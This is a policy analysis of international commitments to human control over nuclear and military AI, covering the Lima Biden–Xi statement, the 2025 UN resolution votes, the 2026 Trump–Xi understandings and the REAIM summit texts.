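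If that is true of the Declaration, its value lies mainly in the teaching, and the text outlines what to teach. The teaching seems to have lasted about a year. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits, which middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea have led from the start, could take over some of the work.

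## Human control over nuclear weapons and the US–China statements

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. How much control they have promised depends on the wording, which has changed several times since 2022. The narrowest version covers only the decision to use a weapon. Broader versions also cover nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. China, which has not joined the American Political Declaration, has accepted the narrowest version.

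### The 2022 commitment by France, Britain and the United States

The commitment to maintain human control over nuclear weapons began as one line in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) submitted to that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments said they "will maintain human control and involvement" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a state's own decisions about using nuclear weapons.

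The paper does not mention AI, so the commitment applies to automation of any kind, including simple, decades-old software. A government cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is not AI. The three governments also called the commitment "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account it described what they already did.

In the same list, the three governments promised to keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. This promise is less famous but may matter as much, because few people would say that a leader with thirty seconds to respond to a computer is making a decision, even if the leader is formally in control.

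Russia was unlikely to join this text, which condemned its invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions". The review conference ended that August without an agreed document because Russia objected to the draft, so the commitment remained a statement by three allies. The United States included a similar sentence in the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023 but had dropped it by November. The wording reappeared in a 2024 summit text on military AI.

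### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

In May 2024, Paul Dean of the US State Department publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. China made a shorter one six months later.

When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before and called it an important step on AI safety and risk (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

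Each government published its own readout, a summary of the meeting that the other side need not have agreed to, and the leaders did not sign a joint document. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese readout echoed the American sentence. Both governments have therefore supported the commitment in writing, which is not true of all the later understandings between Xi and Donald Trump.

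The Lima sentence is weaker than the 2022 commitment in both wording and scope. In 2022, three governments said what they "will" do, while Biden and Xi affirmed a "need". Either government seems unlikely to argue that it recognised the need but never promised to meet it, but the wording leaves room for that argument. The Lima sentence also does not define "human control" or set up a body to discuss its meaning. The next sentence in the American readout, on developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", is only a practice standard.

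### A warning at three in the morning

Suppose a nuclear-armed country has an AI early-warning system that combines satellite and radar data. At three in the morning, it reports with 96 per cent confidence that forty missiles are heading for the country's missile silos. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine offshore may take less than half that. After officers have checked the report and woken the head of government, the leader may have six minutes to decide whether to launch the country's missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them.

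The Lima wording covers the last step, the decision to launch. It forbids the government to connect the warning system to the launchers so that missiles are fired on the system's report alone. Requiring a person to approve the launch is a safeguard because a software fault then cannot start a nuclear war on its own.

#### The warning itself

The Lima wording does not require a person to check warnings of an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for rocket launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, not to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Replacing him with software would therefore have removed the person who caught the mistake without breaking the commitment made in Lima, as long as the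 Soviet leader still made the final decision.

The 96 per cent figure may also be unreliable. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that there is little data for training or testing such systems. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers rely heavily on simulations, and a system that does well in simulations may fail in operation. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats. A leader who is given the figure in the middle of the night cannot detect these problems, and may trust it because it looks more objective than an officer's opinion.

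#### Advice on what to do next

A second program might give the leader three plans for retaliation, estimate the deaths from each and recommend one. The leader would still make the choice, but the program would control which options appear and how prominently. It might put "wait for confirmation" at the bottom of the screen or leave it out.

Some people would welcome such a tool. Daryl Kimball, who heads a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, described their view in a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), they think automation could help commanders "up to and including the president" make such selections. Kimball worries that speed may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. Staff officers write most nuclear plans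 years before anyone might use them, and an error made then could easily remain in the plan until a crisis.

#### Launch by somebody else

The leader might also be dead or out of contact. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Such delegation is compatible with the Lima wording, which requires a human decision but does not specify who must make it.

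The Lima sentence is harder to apply if a leader approves a rule in advance, such as "launch if the capital is destroyed and all contact is lost", and a machine carries it out. A government could claim that a human made the decision when the leader switched the system on. Most people would find this a poor excuse, but the Lima sentence does not rule it out. The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine in the 1980s. By most accounts, its Perimeter system, once activated in a crisis, would check for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, then give a few officers in a bunker the authority to launch. On these accounts, a person still had to take the last step, so Perimeter would probably satisfy what Biden and Xi affirmed.

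### What "informing and executing" adds

The 2022 wording covers more of the events of that night. Checking whether the forty missiles exist is clearly critical to informing the leader's decision, so a government bound by this wording has to keep people like Petrov in that role. The program that plans retaliation also informs the decision, so a person should supervise it. "Executing" covers the steps after the leader gives the order, when officers check that it is genuine and pass it on, and crews launch the missiles. A government that automated this whole chain would break the promise, even if its president had personally given the order. Letting a machine launch under a rule approved months earlier would very likely break it too.

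The promise still leaves plenty of room for argument because it applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions are critical. A program that discards most of the raw sensor data before an analyst sees any of it might count as critical or as routine data processing. Human "involvement" can also be slight. An officer who has twenty seconds to accept a computer's assessment, made with 96 per cent confidence, is involved. The three governments did not explain what "control" requires beyond involvement.

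AI could help keep the promise of sufficient time. If software combines the satellite and radar data in one minute instead of three, the leader gains two minutes, which is the kind of benefit supporters of AI in nuclear command have in mind. But the armed forces might then plan for a faster response and use up the time saved. The promise helps here because it can make clear to planners that the extra minutes are for the leader.

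There is no public explanation of why China accepted the narrow wording rather than the broad one. China discloses very little about its nuclear command system, and a sentence about sensors and communications would invite far more questions about that system than a sentence about the final decision.

### The UN resolution and the nuclear-armed states

States without nuclear weapons wanted a broader commitment than the Lima sentence. On 1 December 2025 they used their majority in the UN General Assembly to adopt a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Michael Klare, who covers the subject for an American arms control magazine, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports on the committee stage.

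In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. This covers the entire system, whereas the 2022 wording covers only the critical actions. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to tell other governments how they put those policies into practice, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not create legal duties, despite the verb "demands".

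The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The table shows these states' votes, the explanations that RSIS reports, and what is publicly known about their nuclear policies.

| State | Vote | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Promised human control in 2022 and 2024; objected that the resolution left out the benefits of AI |
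| United Kingdom | Against | Promised human control in 2022; same objection |
| France | Against | Promised human control in 2022; same objection |
| Russia | Against | Considered the debate premature until nuclear-weapon states had discussed the matter themselves; its doctrine leaves the decision on use to the president |
| China | Abstained | Affirmed human control in 2024; gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
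| India | Abstained | Its 2003 doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise nuclear retaliation |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Wanted a text that covered risks outside command systems and recognised that states differ in their practices and openness |
| Israel | Against | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Against | A 2022 law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system |

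North Korea's law is the only public text that appears to conflict with human control over nuclear weapons. "Automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose their leader, which would delegate the decision to people rather than to a machine. The law is unclear on this point, and the ambiguity may help the government discourage attempts to kill its leader.

The three Western governments voted against a demand that resembles their own promise of 2022. They said the text ignored the benefits of AI. This objection is defensible, because a resolution that requires human oversight of every part of the system could burden software that only routes messages or predicts when a radar needs repair. RSIS suggests another motive, that nuclear-weapon states may have feared even a non-binding text would create expectations about their conduct. According to Klare, the US delegation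 warned of "a global governance regime" when it voted against the broader resolution on military AI in the same session. The three governments did not withdraw their promise by raising these objections, but they showed that they want to interpret it themselves.

The resolution's preamble quotes the 2022 wording and attributes it to France and Britain, but not to the United States, which had signed the same paper. It attributes only the narrower 2024 statement to the United States. The resolution gives no reason for the omission. Anyone who relied on the UN text alone would think that the United States had promised less than it did.

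*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution still keeps the subject under discussion, because it put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired that February. The conference could have given the five recognised nuclear-weapon states a common text on human control, but they still have none, and Russia has joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 wording.

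*UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that 75 countries seeking to abolish nuclear weapons called again on 4 December for nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They made the call at the first conference to review the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the ban, said it had still influenced them, but gave examples unrelated to AI: a British inquiry and a French compensation law for people harmed by nuclear tests.

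### Law and doctrine behind the promise

Several US domestic texts match the promise, and most of them are executive policies. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In October 2024 it issued rules on AI for national security agencies, and the prohibited uses included removing that human. The wording of these commitments is fairly strong, but a later president can replace either document without congressional approval.

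The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The statement carries no penalty for violations. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties proposed a firmer measure that would have barred the government from spending money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

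None of this keeps AI out of American nuclear forces. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for those forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret "vast data streams". Kimball quotes this with alarm in the speech that the Arms Control Association published. This use of AI is consistent with the Lima statement, which does not restrict data analysis. It may also be consistent with the 2022 commitment, but that depends on what the human analysts still do, which the public cannot know.

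China's general nuclear doctrine supports the promise it made in Lima. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has said that it will never use nuclear weapons first. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the weapons, and for decades China stored most warheads apart from its missiles. A country that plans to absorb an attack before it retaliates has little need for a machine to make launch decisions in minutes. If China keeps to this doctrine, the promise requires it to give up very little.

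That may be changing. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces, China is building early-warning satellites and radars and wants to be able to launch a counterstrike before incoming warheads land. If so, a Chinese leader could one day face the six-minute decision described above, and Chinese planners would have a stronger reason to automate the steps before it. China does not appear to have published any rule on AI in nuclear command. Nobody in Beijing can therefore cite a written policy and ask whether the military is obeying it, as a US senator can with the Pentagon, and it would be unwise to do so even if such a policy existed.

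### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in late September 2026. Shortly before the summit, Trump had posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi, by contrast, said that the development of AI should remain "always under human control". His phrase covers AI as a whole, does not mention weapons, and is too vague to determine which acts would violate it.

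The summit's results were procedural. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November. The two sides would also call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

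CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Confirmation by both governments is firmer evidence of the channel than a claim by one. The channel is a confidence-building measure that does not limit how either country uses AI.

A channel could be useful in the early-warning case, because a leader who doubts the computer's report could ask the other government whether it has fired anything. The reply might be a lie, and six minutes leaves little time to find an interpreter, but asking is still better than not asking. The greater problem is that the other side may not answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers over an existing secure line, and China declined.

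Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### The Shenzhen understanding

The two presidents met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

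Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump said only that the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China's account said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). This wording repeats what Xi had said in September and is compatible with Bessent's version, but it does not confirm a rule about military operations.

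After Trump visited China in May 2026, the White House said that the leaders had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that Chinese statements affirmed neither point. This is a reason to be careful with one-sided accounts. Bessent may well have fairly summarised what Xi said in Shenzhen. Unlike the Lima statement, however, Xi's remarks have no Chinese text, so the United States would struggle to hold China to them.

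Bessent's wording is also hard to apply, because the part about human involvement covers "any" military decision, while the part about autonomy covers only "major" actions. He returned to the narrower wording in the same interview, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower reading is more plausible, because many warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval, and neither navy is likely to have agreed to give them up.

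"Major" certainly includes a nuclear strike and presumably an invasion, but it is much less clear whether it includes a cyberattack on a power grid or a drone sinking a patrol boat. An action that starts small can also have serious consequences. If an autonomous Chinese vessel fired on a Philippine ship in disputed waters, the action might be minor in military terms but could still draw in the United States, which has a mutual defense treaty with the Philippines. China and the United States could each apply their own definition of "major" in good faith and not discover that the definitions differ until after a deadly incident.

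Human "involvement" is a weaker requirement than human "control". A general who approves each strike is involved, but so is a technician who starts the system in the morning, or, in the early-warning case, a junior officer who forwards the computer's recommendation. Bessent spoke of military decisions "that SI makes", which suggests that the machine decides while a human is present. Lima reserved only the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. If Bessent's account is accurate, Shenzhen extended the idea to conventional war but weakened the requirement from control to involvement.

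At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the US nor China had explained how their understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put it in writing.

### A cheap promise or a useful first agreement

The sceptics' argument about shallow agreements applies to these statements too, because leaders have little reason to let a computer control their nuclear weapons, and Xi in particular is not known for giving away authority. Perry World House observes that governments have found it "relatively easy" to disavow systems that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. It argues that the consequences of military AI come from how organisations adopt it through training, doctrine and routine. On this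 view, Biden and Xi settled the easy question but did not address warning and planning, where armed forces are introducing AI. Neither country is known to have changed its policies or practices after the Lima meeting.

This criticism is right about what the Lima statement covers, but less convincing about how much the two countries gave up by making it. If states could make the promise without giving anything up, all nine nuclear-armed states should have made it by now, and Russia has not, although the United States asked it to. China also took time to agree. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI. China may have hesitated for another year because it disliked discussing its nuclear forces at all, in which case the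 sentence from Lima was a small concession.

The commitment to human control may also become harder to keep. Missiles are getting faster, and China appears to be moving towards a posture that would require quick launch decisions. An officer in one of the two countries will eventually propose saving time by letting an AI system act before a human decides. Opponents could then cite their head of state's commitment. This is a modest advantage, and it is greater in the United States, where the commitment also appears in written policy, than in China.

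The supporters' best evidence is that the subject stayed on the US–China agenda after a change of president. Trump's administration opposes most international texts on AI and voted against the UN resolution, yet it publicized an understanding with China that goes beyond nuclear weapons. Perry World House thinks AI in the nuclear field may offer more room for agreement than other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. It also thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of keeping up with the technology, because armed forces adopt new tools slowly and an agreement made now would still be relevant for years.

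Lima was a useful first agreement, but it has no good successor yet. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of force in vaguer words, and it has no text that both sides accept. A better successor would extend China's existing promise to the warning stage, for instance by requiring trained officers to examine the sensor data before anyone reports an attack to the leader. The United States already accepts something like this under the 2022 wording. China would have to say more about its warning system than it ever has, and both countries would need a way to verify the promise, which is harder than drafting it.

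## The REAIM summit texts on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring governments, companies and researchers together to discuss how armed forces should use AI. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States also presented its Political Declaration. Summits followed in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each produced a legally non-binding text for governments to endorse: the Call to Action, the Blueprint for Action and the Pathways to Action, respectively. China endorsed only the first text, and the United States only the first two. Many more states endorsed the broad nuclear wording of 2022 through the Blueprint, but the Pathways left it out.

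### What the three texts contain

| | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states at the summit | 57 | 61 | 35 (45 by July 2026) |
| States that stayed out or had no invitation | Russia, Israel | China, Russia, India, Israel | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |
| Human role in decisions | Humans "remain responsible and accountable" | "Appropriate human involvement", including judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems "should support, not replace" human judgement |
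| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | No mention |

The first REAIM summit (2023) produced a Call to Action of 25 paragraphs. Many of them only record what the endorsers "recognise", "acknowledge" or "stress". In paragraph 6, the endorsers go further and promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This does not require humans to make the decisions themselves, so an army could let software choose every target and still comply, as long as an officer was accountable for mistakes.

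Paragraph 12 stresses human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". A cautious government could read this as a warning that hurried people supervise badly, and a less cautious one as permission to supervise less when time is short. Human rights experts complained that the Call did not address AI-guided drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

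The Seoul summit produced a firmer text, the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024). Paragraph 5 calls it "especially crucial" that humans stay in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions about using nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had used almost the same words in 2022. The Blueprint adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", probably to reassure states like those that, by Depp's account, had kept a similar sentence out of the Political Declaration.

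Paragraph 9 of the Blueprint, which deals with conventional force, calls for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. The text does not specify which measures are appropriate. The paragraph is firmer about responsibility, which "can never be transferred to machines".

The REAIM Pathways to Action, agreed in A Coruña, has no clause on nuclear weapons and does not contain the phrase "human control". No government has withdrawn the 2024 Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons, and the Pathways is presented as building on the Blueprint. But a state that endorsed only the Pathways would have promised nothing about nuclear weapons. There appears to be no public explanation for the omission.

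The organisers had heard the case for a nuclear clause. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Denise Garcia, a representative of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, said in A Coruña that governments must outlaw the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The first summit had set up the Commission as an independent body to advise governments. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025 at a UN Security Council debate that South Korea had convened, according to Bruun and colleagues. In the Pathways, governments only "take note" of the report, a diplomatic formula for acknowledging a document without approving it. They did adopt the idea in its title, that armed forces should plan for responsible use from the first design stage until they retire a system.

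In other respects the Pathways is the most demanding of the three texts. It recommends a training and familiarisation phase before personnel use a system in operations (paragraph 13), links each system to the defined uses for which it has passed its tests (paragraph 15), and calls for audit trails and incident reports (paragraph 18). The Blueprint encouraged states to develop procedures for legal review, but paragraph 16 of the Pathways tells them to "conduct" reviews of AI-enabled weapons. Most states already have this duty under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, although the United States never ratified it. These provisions are fairly soft conditions of use. The Pathways is more specific than the earlier texts about what an army should do before it fields a system, but less specific about what people must control afterwards.

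### Support, not replace

Paragraph 12 of the Pathways is the closest the 2026 text comes to reserving a decision for humans. It concerns decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions, such as which building to strike or which route a convoy should take. These systems, which make up most of the AI in a modern headquarters, "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are the subject of separate talks in Geneva.

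The rest of the paragraph leaves the degree of human involvement open, requiring only that it be "appropriate" in light of the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the training and fatigue of the people involved, and the risks and benefits, "among other factors". An artillery headquarters might use software that ranks enemy vehicles and proposes a gun for each. If the duty officer approves two hundred proposals in a night and rejects none, fatigue is a reason to add a second person or slow the work down. The benefits of speed are a reason not to, because the vehicles may escape or fire first while somebody checks. The paragraph does not rank these factors or set a minimum, such as a time for each decision, so the commander could defend either arrangement as appropriate.

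A critic could still use the first sentence to object to some practices. An army that let the software's ranking direct its guns, with no human decision in between, would have replaced human judgement, whatever the context. If officers were present but never looked at the evidence, the critic could reasonably argue the same, but there is no agreed standard for settling the argument.

The wording that introduces the recommendations weakens all of them. Governments "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", including states, industry, universities and civil society, to carry them out. Paragraph 12 recommends only that they "emphasise" that systems should support judgement. An endorsing state, which is presumably among those invited, could emphasise this principle and still field software that makes the decisions alone. In the Political Declaration, by contrast, endorsing states "will" implement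 the measures.

The invitation makes practical sense because governments cannot make promises on behalf of companies and universities, and REAIM has always sought to include both. But the drafters could have written separate lists of commitments for states and requests for everyone else. The Blueprint has the same defect, and some of its paragraphs invite states to "commit" to something. The Call to Action, the oldest text, is the firmest in this respect, since the promise in its paragraph 6 begins with "we will".

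Even the founders of the series doubt that a person should approve every shot. Ermert reports that Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer at the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must always trigger a weapon was outdated, even for conventional weapons. He wanted rules that assign responsibility along the whole chain of command. This position is coherent, and the Pathways fits it well. The text's weakness on human control is therefore partly deliberate and cannot be blamed entirely on states that refused to sign.

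### From 61 endorsing states to 35

The endorsement figures are not directly comparable across summits, because organisers and reporters counted differently at each one. For 2023, GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Press reports gave slightly more than 60. The hosts had not invited Russia, and TechSpot reports that Israel attended but did not sign. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023) mentions guests from 100 countries and 80 government representatives, but neither figure is a count of the governments that could have signed, so the share that endorsed the Call to Action is uncertain.

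The share of attending governments that joined fell from about two-thirds in Seoul to about two-fifths in A Coruña. In Seoul, 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* reports that roughly 30 others, including China, did not. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) adds that India and Israel attended without signing and that the organisers again excluded Russia. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 attending countries signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report.

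By July 2026, the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) had grown to 45 states, ten more than at the summit. That number is not directly comparable with the 61 for Seoul, which dates from the closing day. The list includes three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan.

Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not among the signatories. According to Bruun and colleagues, all five had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI two months before the summit, so they were hardly hostile to the subject. They are also NATO members close to Russia that rely on American protection. Their absence is consistent with both main explanations that people at the summit gave for the low number of signatures.

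One reason was the strain between the United States and Europe. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that these tensions, and uncertainty about the alliance's future, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The United States had endorsed the first two texts under President Biden. Klare notes that President Trump speaks of AI as a race for "global dominance". His administration signed nothing in A Coruña, which gave allies that had followed the United States in endorsing the Blueprint a reason not to sign.

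The other was the fear of accepting limits before a rival does. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called it a "prisoner's dilemma", in which both sides would be better off with restraint, but each fears that the other will take advantage if it goes first. He said that Russia and China were moving very fast. This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because testing targeting software and training the people who use it improves an army whatever Russia does. The dilemma applies to measures that slow an army down, such as a second officer at the artillery headquarters or a long certification process before deployment. It would apply fully to a ban, which the Pathways does not contain.

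Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation is probably the most informative, because it links the loss of support to a change in the text. A government may have to consult its generals before endorsing audit trails, which it can avoid when endorsing a general phrase like "appropriate human involvement".

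China's own account does not explain its refusal. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces a foreign ministry readout in which China's delegate, Li Chijiang, said that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role. The statement on human control is stronger than anything in the Pathways. The article also summarises the views of a Beijing Daily reporter, Jin Liang, who thought that China found "responsible use" too vague, saw the text as favouring countries with a technological lead, and wanted to keep its freedom to develop military AI while it catches up. These are a journalist's inferences, but the last would also explain why China signed the modest 2023 text and neither of its successors.

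### The UN resolutions and the Geneva exchanges

The Netherlands and South Korea also raised military AI at the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and no single state can block a resolution. In Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Replies came from 31 states, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons, and Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments had less developed positions on the wider subject. In a June 2025 report, the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states.

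The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against it, although it had supported the 2024 resolution. China voted in favour, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The vote is not directly comparable with the 35 signatures in A Coruña, because governments were agreeing to different things. According to the text on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the main decision in resolution 80/58 was to hold a three-day meeting in Geneva and have UNODA write a factual summary, so governments gave up nothing by supporting it.

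The meeting, held on 15–17 June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Participants considered measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. One option in between was a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, which would be a political prohibition much stricter than any REAIM text. Participants reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but they largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

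The United States did not attend. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the most detailed account of the meeting, reports that most states wanted a new UN process, and that many preferred an open-ended working group, a negotiating body that any member state can join. China supported the idea. Russia called the REAIM process, to which it had never been invited, "destructive". It said it could accept consensus-based talks that included all the major powers, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. The Commission decides by consensus, so Russia could block any decision there, and American objections had already kept the Commission from meeting formally that year.

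The sponsors also had a timing problem. The General Assembly's disarmament committee meets in October, but the conference that would decide the future of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons was not due until 16–20 November. Many states wanted to know the conference's outcome before committing to anything in the committee. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the months after June to prepare options for the Assembly.

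The June meetings led to one modest institution, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In October, UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI as part of the centre. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The American contribution is hard to reconcile with the country's absence in June. However, research does not commit a government to anything, and Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

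### Whether repeated summits build a norm

Supporters of REAIM hope that repeating these statements will turn them into a norm, a shared expectation strong enough that governments have to justify departing from it. UNIDIR (2026) credits the summits with "catalyzing global momentum on responsible military AI" and says that the regional consultations between them made the debate relevant to countries far from The Hague. Kenya, which hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, which suggests that the series has not lost its purpose.

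The record supports this hope on one point, since governments in all three texts hold people, not machines, responsible for what military AI does. The 2026 version is the most detailed, because it names both states and individuals and warns against "accountability gaps". A defence ministry that blamed an algorithm for a massacre would contradict a position that dozens of governments have endorsed at three summits. The absence of China and the United States from the Pathways changes little, because both accepted the principle in 2023.

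The REAIM texts have not moved steadily in any direction on human control. The 2023 text had nothing on nuclear weapons, the 2024 Blueprint had a strong sentence on them, and the 2026 text again had nothing. The Blueprint also introduced human control over the use of force, which was later weakened to human involvement. A norm needs fairly stable content, and anyone citing REAIM against a government that automated part of its nuclear warning system would have to use the Blueprint and explain why its successor omits the subject.

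US practice is a test of how much the texts restrain a state that endorses them. Klare reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran from February to April 2026. The United States had endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint, which both required it to keep people responsible and involved, and it may well have done so. But outsiders cannot tell from the wording whether it did enough, and the wording would have allowed much heavier reliance on the software.

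Money is another difficulty. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Blueprint would not advance the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources to carrying it out. The Pathways partly addresses this by encouraging each state to appoint an official to coordinate responsible military AI and by calling for more training and cooperation with developing countries, but it contains no budget, deadline or duty to report.

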